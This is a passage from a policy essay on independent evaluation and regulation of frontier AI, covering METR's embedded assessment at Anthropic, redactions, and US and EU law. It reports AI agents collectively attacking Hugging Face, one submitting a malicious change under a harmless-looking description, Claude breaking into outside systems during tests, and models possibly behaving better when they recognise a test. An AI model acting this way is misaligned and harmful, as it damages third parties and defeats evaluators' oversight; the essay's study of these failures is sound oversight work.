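Nine out of 43 is about 21%, but with so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could easily be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even 11% would be bad for a model that acts on real systems, though ordinary customers would not normally use a version without safeguards.

While testing the model's abilities, the institute also learned something about its inclinations. A more isolated test would probably not have shown this, but it would have spared the people affected. The institute published a report on the incident in August and no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests.

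The Hugging Face attack also began in a hacking test with safeguards off. OpenAI had disabled the filters that normally block hacking by GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that made up about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues thought such filters would probably have blocked many of the attackers' actions. Anyone who tests a model without its safeguards needs to contain it very carefully, which OpenAI and the institute both failed to do.

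### Why a clean result can mislead

Even if all 43 of the institute's runs had gone well, the true rate of misbehaviour could statistically still have been as high as about 7%. To be reasonably confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs roughly 30,000 runs without misbehaviour, all resembling real use. Frontier developers run their models so many times that even failures this rare would happen often.

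#### Too little time

Evaluators rarely have time to run many tests. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for what it called a preliminary assessment of the model's AI research abilities. It ran a few tests itself, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary of the assessment, though METR approved the final text.

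Ten days may be enough to judge roughly how good a model is at research, but it is much less useful for finding behaviour that appears only when many agents run together for a long time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things as a group that none could have done alone, so an evaluator who tested the same models one at a time might have seen nothing worse than an agent trying to cheat on a hard task.

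#### Companies supplying the evidence

A company can unintentionally give an evaluator misleading evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during hacking tests, and disclosed three in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search relied on AI agents and missed a batch of transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the missing batch in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it.

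That incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. So when Anthropic published its sabotage risk report on that model in February, and when METR reviewed the report in March, neither knew that the model had already broken into a real system. METR could have read everything Anthropic had written about the model's safety and still missed the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That is much better evidence, but Anthropic might never have gathered it if METR hadn't asked for transcripts.

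Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters for chemical and biological dangers had contained a gap for eleven months. An evaluator relying on the company's description of its filters during that time would have missed the gap too.

#### Models that recognise tests

In March, METR warned that models recognising tests might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have since encountered the same problem. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better, but they disagree about whether the cause was better training or the newer models realising they were being tested. Running the same test again won't settle the question, since both explanations predict a good result. More realistic tests would help, but a completely realistic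 test may affect real people, as the institute discovered.

Bad behaviour in a test can exaggerate the danger, just as good behaviour can hide it. A model that believes nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's four incidents, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. A company should still not take much comfort from the possible exaggeration, because Claude broke into real systems.

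#### Methods that lag behind the models

Tests of ability stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point by August, and the company was less confident than before in rating the risk from automated research "low". Cotra points out that when a model scores well on a company's alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or only better at the benchmarks.

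Investigators have similar trouble with their own tools. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

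The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent check, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

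The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They think a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. But they did not have time to read everything by hand, and the next incident may well involve more agents.

Cotra thinks evaluators should spend less effort checking companies' existing claims and more producing new evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risks and testing them in many different ways. The Hugging Face investigation came fairly close to this. The investigators described their methods but did not publish the instructions they gave their analysis agents, which makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes the investigators missed.

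## Publishing findings that the company wants kept confidential

An evaluator with good access learns things that the company does not want published. Whether and how the evaluator can publish them depends on the contract, which can let the company approve, redact, delay or correct the report.

### What a company can do to a report

Approval is the most dangerous of these powers, because a company that has it can block a report without anyone outside learning that the report existed. Redaction is milder because the report still comes out, but a company that removes enough evidence can leave conclusions that nobody can check. Delay matters more in AI than in most industries, because a warning about a model is of little use once the company has replaced it. Letting the company correct factual mistakes is mostly good, as long as it doesn't lead to negotiating over tone.

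The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) explains in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic now sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make them remove certain kinds of information, but they can say publicly whether they think the removal was justified. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publishing rights plus employee-like access, and so far METR is the only one. Anthropic says its other evaluators have narrower rights to publish, which suggests that it still has to approve what they write.

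METR's publication terms have changed quickly. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut any part of the review that METR published on 20 October. For an assessment published on 5 November, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. On paper, the terms for METR's embedded team allow redaction only in the predefined categories.

METR's approach to transparency, set out on 14 October, preserves its right to say whether a company redacted anything important. This right is modest, but without it readers could mistake a heavily redacted report for a complete one.

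Publication delays have not been much of a problem for METR recently. Its staff finished work at Anthropic on 29 October and published a week later. In the spring pilot, METR gave companies a week's notice of the public report and used that week to make small corrections and add information the companies supplied. The AI Evaluator Forum wants contracts to set a time limit on delays, which would protect evaluators with less bargaining power.

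METR has also found a good way to handle corrections. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research. It wrote the second because Anthropic was going to make changes, but it recommended the original to readers and listed the differences between the two. In the original, METR pointed out, for example, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". If METR had published only the later version, readers would have found it harder to tell what Anthropic had fixed after being challenged.

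### What METR saw at Anthropic

The November assessment is the best test so far of how these terms work when the evidence is sensitive. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If AI systems can build better AI systems with less and less human help, progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also gave METR forecasts for a future model and analyses of how much AI was speeding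 up its work. METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

The access was better than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so there was nothing to redact. The power to cancel part of an investigation may matter more than the power to redact, because it keeps the evaluator from reaching a finding at all. METR did tell readers that the check had been dropped.

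### About twice as fast

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team held this view, and they said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that AECI scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it.

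The 95% confidence interval for that figure is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. METR also tried different assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range better reflects the uncertainty.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier scores. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks also have few hard questions left, and Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later period look faster.

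METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

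In informal polls on Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, and the gap between 12 and 2 is a good reason to distrust them. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result, and the experiment may fail.

### What Anthropic removed

METR said at the top of the page that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better results from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

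Readers can still look up the scores of released models, see how the estimate changes with the assumptions, and judge whether METR's reasoning makes sense. But Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could also fit a different explanation, that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and then continued at the old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. Readers have to trust METR to report those scores correctly, and METR has to trust Anthropic to have measured them correctly.

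The redactions do the most harm to readers trying to judge what happens next. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Someone deciding whether AI development needs to slow down would probably care more about whether the acceleration will continue than about the exact speed last October.

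METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", so its independence matters more than usual. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic around the time of the assessment and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. METR was open about both problems, but a reader who suspects it of going easy on Anthropic cannot test that suspicion without the missing evidence.

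### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much readers can miss when a company decides what to leave out. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2, but in the private version it acknowledged that the speed-up could plausibly be higher. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

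This is a useful test case because the missing caveat would not have helped a rival build anything. It contained only Anthropic's doubt about its own estimate, with no training method or technical detail. Anthropic later let METR publish a figure of about two for its overall acceleration, so the number itself can hardly have been dangerous to disclose.

The doubt mattered because Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a danger sign, and METR's figures show how hard it is to say whether AI has caused one. If Anthropic is moving twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised its pace to about 1.8 times the old one. METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives about 1.2, and its higher figure of 3 gives about 2.6. This arithmetic is rough and describes October, whereas the risk report covered models from July. But the evidence did not justify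 a confident public statement that the speed-up was below 2.

METR's review, published with the assessment, said only that the July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. From reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

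Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private report and evidently not stopping METR from revealing that the two versions differed. A company that used redaction mainly to avoid embarrassment would probably have cut that disclosure first.

### The House of Commons asks for an explanation

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment. Among other things, he asked what the redactions were based on.

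Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White, replied on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White described the material as "highly commercially sensitive" and said it could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

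The letter openly acknowledged the drawbacks of secrecy but offered the committee no other way to check the findings. Anthropic could have proposed a private briefing, or let an adviser to the committee read the report at its offices without taking notes. White's reasons for withholding the information apply mainly to publication. They are much weaker as reasons not to show it to a few people under strict conditions, although MPs and their advisers could still leak it.

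Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting any assessment. He thinks the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena would be a much more serious threat than a letter from a British committee, since Anthropic is an American company.

### Would the information really help rivals?

The claim is plausible for at least some of what Anthropic removed. Competitors can learn how much they could gain from better algorithms by seeing an accurate estimate of what another company has gained, and details of its bottlenecks might help them avoid the same ones. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety policy, made a similar argument but conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. People who worry about a race between AI companies also have reason to want such details kept private, because publishing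 them could speed it up.

But the two reasons in White's letter don't deserve equal weight. Preventing an even faster race is in the public interest, while protecting commercially sensitive information is mainly in the interest of Anthropic, which had a lot to protect. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the company was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing ever. They also pointed out that the findings were awkwardly timed, since they showed Anthropic speeding up while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down.

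It is hard to say whether these incentives encouraged or discouraged redaction, because evidence of rapid progress might impress investors but could also alarm regulators. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, so outsiders have no independent opinion on whether each redaction was necessary.

The argument is also much weaker for evidence about safety. Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's methods for monitoring and training models. She argues that they mostly learn through public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. System cards and risk reports are usually too vague for another company to copy what works. If Anthropic published a detailed account of how its monitoring failed, that might well help its competitors, but it would also help everyone else.

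Biological and chemical weapons are a separate case, because information about them can be dangerous whoever reads it. SecureBio reviewed that part of Anthropic's February risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact its findings. SecureBio received the full report and 110 extra pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 further questions over two months. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very small but not negligible risk of helping someone make known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk of helping them make new ones. Few people would want all the evidence for that conclusion published, whatever they think about Anthropic keeping commercial secrets.

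A company should have to give a specific reason for each redaction. "This would help rivals train models" is a reason to hide a training method, but not to hide a caveat, an incident or a graph that would be just as informative with rounded numbers.

### Keeping a secret while letting someone check it

A company can sometimes avoid redactions by not sharing a secret. Anthropic normally withholds its models' architecture, or internal design, from METR's embedded team. It argues that architecture rarely matters for assessing risk and that a leak would be especially damaging. It says staff can get approval to share it when it does matter. This seems sensible for architecture, but it would not have worked for the November assessment, where the sensitive evidence was often the evidence METR needed most.

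| Method | What outsiders gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator lists what the company withheld | They can see how large the gap is | They still don't know what the evidence shows |
| The board or a regulator reads the full report | Someone with authority can question the findings | The reader may lack expertise or have reasons to stay quiet |
| A second evaluator reads everything | They get another opinion on the evidence and the redactions | One more organisation could leak the secrets |
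| Redactions expire after a fixed time | They eventually see the evidence for themselves | The evidence may arrive too late to affect decisions |

A list like METR's takes little effort to produce, and every evaluator should publish one. It would be more useful if the evaluator also said what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone, because readers could then see how much its conclusion depended on other evidence. METR did something close to this in its May review. It said that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but that other evidence had since persuaded it.

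Giving the full report to a company's board poses little risk to confidentiality, since directors can usually see confidential material. It helps if managers have been keeping bad news from the board, but does little to reassure the public. A government body would be more credible. Britain's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, and White praised that partnership in the letter. The institute could read the unredacted assessment and tell Byrne's committee whether the redactions were reasonable, without revealing the secrets.

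A second evaluator could do the same for the public, as METR has already done for Anthropic's own reports. In 2025, METR reviewed the company's pilot risk report and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. In its October 2026 review, METR urged Anthropic to publish four pieces of information it had withheld. But nobody outside has yet done this for METR's November assessment. Evaluators also do not always check what a company leaves out. In the updated version of its May review, METR said it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to exclude non-public evidence from the report.

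Every extra reader makes a leak more likely. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and its team inside Anthropic is cut off from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. A second evaluator would need similar precautions. Preferably, it would also have no close ties to the first, since evaluators who are friends might overlook the same mistake.

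Expiry dates on confidentiality suit AI well because many technical secrets go out of date quickly. Anthropic could agree to release each redacted item after a year unless it persuaded an outside reader that the item was still dangerous. METR could lodge a sealed copy with a third party so that nobody could alter it in the meantime. Delayed release would not help anyone decide what to do now, but it would let other researchers judge how well METR had interpreted the evidence, and evaluators would know that someone would eventually check their work. Information that could help someone make a weapon should stay secret for much longer.

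## Giving the findings consequences

A company can agree with everything in an evaluator's report and change nothing. Few evaluators can prevent this, so a finding matters only if the company or somebody else is willing to act on it.

### What companies do when no law compels them

The best evidence comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, of which 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and pointed to a possible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. The researchers had set criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 met them.

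For each of the 179 findings, the study looked for a specific and proportionate public response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company itself had documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. The study found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action.

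This does not prove that companies ignored 86% of the serious problems, because the researchers would not have counted fixes that a company made quietly or while retraining the model for other reasons. Fixes made before release can also leave little public trace. The sample excludes findings that evaluators never published.

Still, companies generally like to publicise safety improvements, so their silence is some evidence that they did nothing. Even if they had quietly fixed half of the 154, 77 significant findings would remain unfixed, or 43% of the total. The true figure could be higher or lower, and outsiders have no way to find out.

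The easiest remedy would be to make companies respond to findings in writing. America's National Transportation Safety Board cannot order anyone to follow its safety recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must formally respond within 90 days to those it receives. An AI company could promise to do the same, stating what it would fix, by when, and why it rejected any other recommendations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that public recommendations and developer responses can support accountability even when the evaluator publishes only a summary. The Belfer researchers also want someone to verify the fixes, as regulators of food, drugs and transport do.

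### California, New York and Illinois

A law can require a company to disclose information, allow audits, or stop doing something dangerous. American states have concentrated on disclosure. Only Illinois requires audits, and no state lets an auditor or official block a release.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Much the same companies | Much the same companies |
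| What must an outsider check? | Nothing | Nothing | Compliance with the act and the company's internal controls, every year |
| When does it start? | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| How soon must companies report a serious incident? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
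| Who can block a release? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds in California's law and New York's amended law. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework. But Akerman, another law firm, points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a company follows its framework.

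An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), this requirement was dropped as part of an effort to address opponents' concerns. The same changes raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

Even the disclosure duties have large gaps. In California, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, argues that the law will often not cover an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks someone else's computers. California has ordered a review of the definition.

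Another weakness is that the laws apply to models based on how much computing power was used to train them. LawAI notes that public data do not show whether the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build very dangerous models below that threshold.

California has since started preparing for audits without requiring any. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new California laws. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. A register could keep out incompetent firms, but it could also hinder independent researchers if the state defines "audit" too broadly. The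 coalition, which testified for both measures, adds that Virginia is studying how to license auditors.

Illinois has gone furthest. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains how the audits will work. The company hires an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

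Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. The penalties are small. The fine for a first failure to have an audit would be at most $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderately thorough audit would cost. The terrible publicity would probably keep any leading developer from skipping the audit to save money, but the fine adds very little to that deterrent.

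The more serious problem is that the auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company that wrote an undemanding one and followed it faithfully could get an excellent report. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks full of phrases like "may consider", and it is hard for an auditor to establish that a company failed to consider something. Illinois also lets companies choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat did before its experiment. The law's main advance is that developers can no longer opt out of an audit.

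### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has much stronger powers. Its AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Companies can show that they comply by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

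Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. The code has two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. It can also do without them if it started looking early and could not find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

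Both exceptions seem reasonable, because repeating a full evaluation for every minor update would be wasteful and there are few good evaluators. But a company makes the initial case that its new model is similar enough to an old one, and it could offer evaluators such poor access or restrictive terms that the best ones refuse. The AI Office should therefore ask to see what the company offered evaluators before accepting that none were available.

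Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, that is $150 million, fifty times the maximum in Illinois.

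So far, though, enforcement depends a good deal on what companies choose to tell the AI Office. LawAI reports that OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face attack but not about an incident in May, when OpenAI agents flooded a registry of software for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

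OpenAI may have had a legal excuse. The act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding. It is also unclear how far the act covers models that a company uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. LawAI thinks courts should interpret the act broadly, in line with its purpose. Until they do, a company that prefers the narrow reading can leave some of its worst incidents unreported.

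### What is voluntary in Washington

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency was to lead in developing classified tests of the models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for which models the government would review. The order stated that it was not intended to create a licensing system. Just Security, a legal affairs site, points out that Trump could not lawfully have created one without Congress or an existing statute, and the order cited none.

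The government still showed that month how much pressure it could apply, by using export controls against Anthropic's most capable models. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, and the Center for American Progress says the controls forced Fable and Mythos out of public access. Anthropic was able to restore them on 1 July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), OpenAI meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. The paper calls this a de facto approval system.

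That description seems right, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best product overnight will not treat a government request as optional. But this pressure is a poor substitute for law. The government has published no clear criteria for holding back a model, so a company cannot know what it must fix, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on evidence. The pressure is also unlikely to reach every developer. According to another article in Just Security, a voluntary system cannot bind "the developer who would rather not be bound".

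#### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September covers audits rather than releases. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not.

Mascellino summarises the text's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent the models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems found.

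The last layer is valuable because it makes someone responsible for acting on bad news. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). A board committee that received such warnings directly could have overruled the executives, though it might not have, since directors also care about the company's commercial success.

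The accord imposes no penalties or new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

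So the American government has used compulsion over releases, without a public standard for doing so, but has left audits voluntary. Audits could show when compulsion was justified. The six companies later agreed to hire auditors by the end of December, which suggests that the accord has had some effect, but breaking that agreement would not be illegal.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would create two kinds of outside check, including a yearly audit of whether each large developer followed its own framework. The audits would start a year after the bill became law. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The company could pay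 the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other.

"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need an assessment of whether their framework and precautions were good enough. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations to do this. The requirement would fill the biggest gap in the Illinois law.

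The bill, though, oddly accepts a company's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to estimate a new model's benefits as well as its danger. A company could defend a serious risk by predicting enormous benefits, and the people exposed to that risk might get few of them.

The licensing rules are more cleverly designed. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, unlike the arrangement in Gujarat, where strict auditors lost business. But verifiers might protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, which would make their reports much less useful.

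The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This makes sense as a way to avoid burdening small companies, but much less sense if dangerous models keep getting cheaper to train.

Congress has not passed the bill, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would also have restricted state AI laws for three years.

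### A contract, an auditor or an inspector

METR's position inside Anthropic rests on a contract that the company can end. A contract lets a company grant deep access quickly, without waiting for a legislature, but an evaluator working under one can only embarrass the company, not make it fix anything. Some contracts, like the terms of METR's pilot, also let the company withdraw during the work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that such an exit clause can leave the public knowing only that a review took place.

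A law like the one in Illinois makes an audit compulsory, but the auditor still has no power over the company. If the report is bad, the attorney general has to decide whether to sue, and a court may take years to rule. A government inspector is in a stronger position because the company cannot dismiss the inspector, and the inspector's agency can impose the penalty.

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a permanent government team to examine each leading developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could help later, but only in areas where the government had certified that enough capable ones existed. The government would always do some examinations itself, so that its staff kept their skills and could check the verifiers' work. Only the government could judge whether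 a company's safety framework was adequate.

#### What bank supervision can teach

When bank supervisors find a weakness, they can privately tell the bank to fix it, issue formal orders if it does not, and in serious cases limit its business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after a series of scandals over its treatment of customers, and it kept the limit in place until 2025. An AI regulator could limit how much computing power a company used for a new model, or how many of its staff could run one, until the company had fixed its monitoring. Such limits would be easier to use than an outright ban, because a regulator that can only shut a company down will hesitate to act on anything short of a disaster.

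There is decent evidence that supervision makes banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district with similar banks elsewhere that get less attention from supervisors. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

Who supervises also matters. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors downgraded the same banks about twice as often as state supervisors did, perhaps because state supervisors worried more about the local economy. Government supervisors are not always strict, and a national government that sees its AI companies as champions in a race with China might easily be lenient too.

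When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they did identify. They had access and legal power, but they kept gathering evidence while the bank grew. Frontier AI changes much faster than a bank's balance sheet, so an AI inspector would need firm deadlines, with automatic restrictions if a problem wasn't fixed in time.

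Banking also has agreed measures, such as how much capital a bank holds against losses. AI has no comparable measure of misalignment, which makes it harder for an inspector to prove to a court that a company has breached a limit.

#### Leicht's case for outsiders with government backing

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, also wants people inside the companies, but from evaluators like METR rather than the government. He proposes that the government back these evaluators and secure their access. The evaluators would investigate incidents and keep a few people permanently inside each company to read its internal messages, look through logs and ask executives for interviews. If they saw something alarming, they could directly contact someone in government who could intervene.

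Leicht gives several reasons for using outside evaluators. He thinks the government lacks the expertise, and that departments are still fighting over who should control AI policy, so any capacity built in one could be wasted if another won. Outside evaluators can work with whichever department wins. They also know the companies' staff, who might speak less freely to someone from the National Security Agency. And he considers it dangerous to put officials inside important private companies, as China does.

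He would prefer to do this by law but doubts that Congress will act in time. His stopgap is what he calls government by phone call, in which the White House tells companies it wants them to admit evaluators, and they agree because they fear what might happen if they refuse. He concedes that this is "objectionable" and might not be constitutional.

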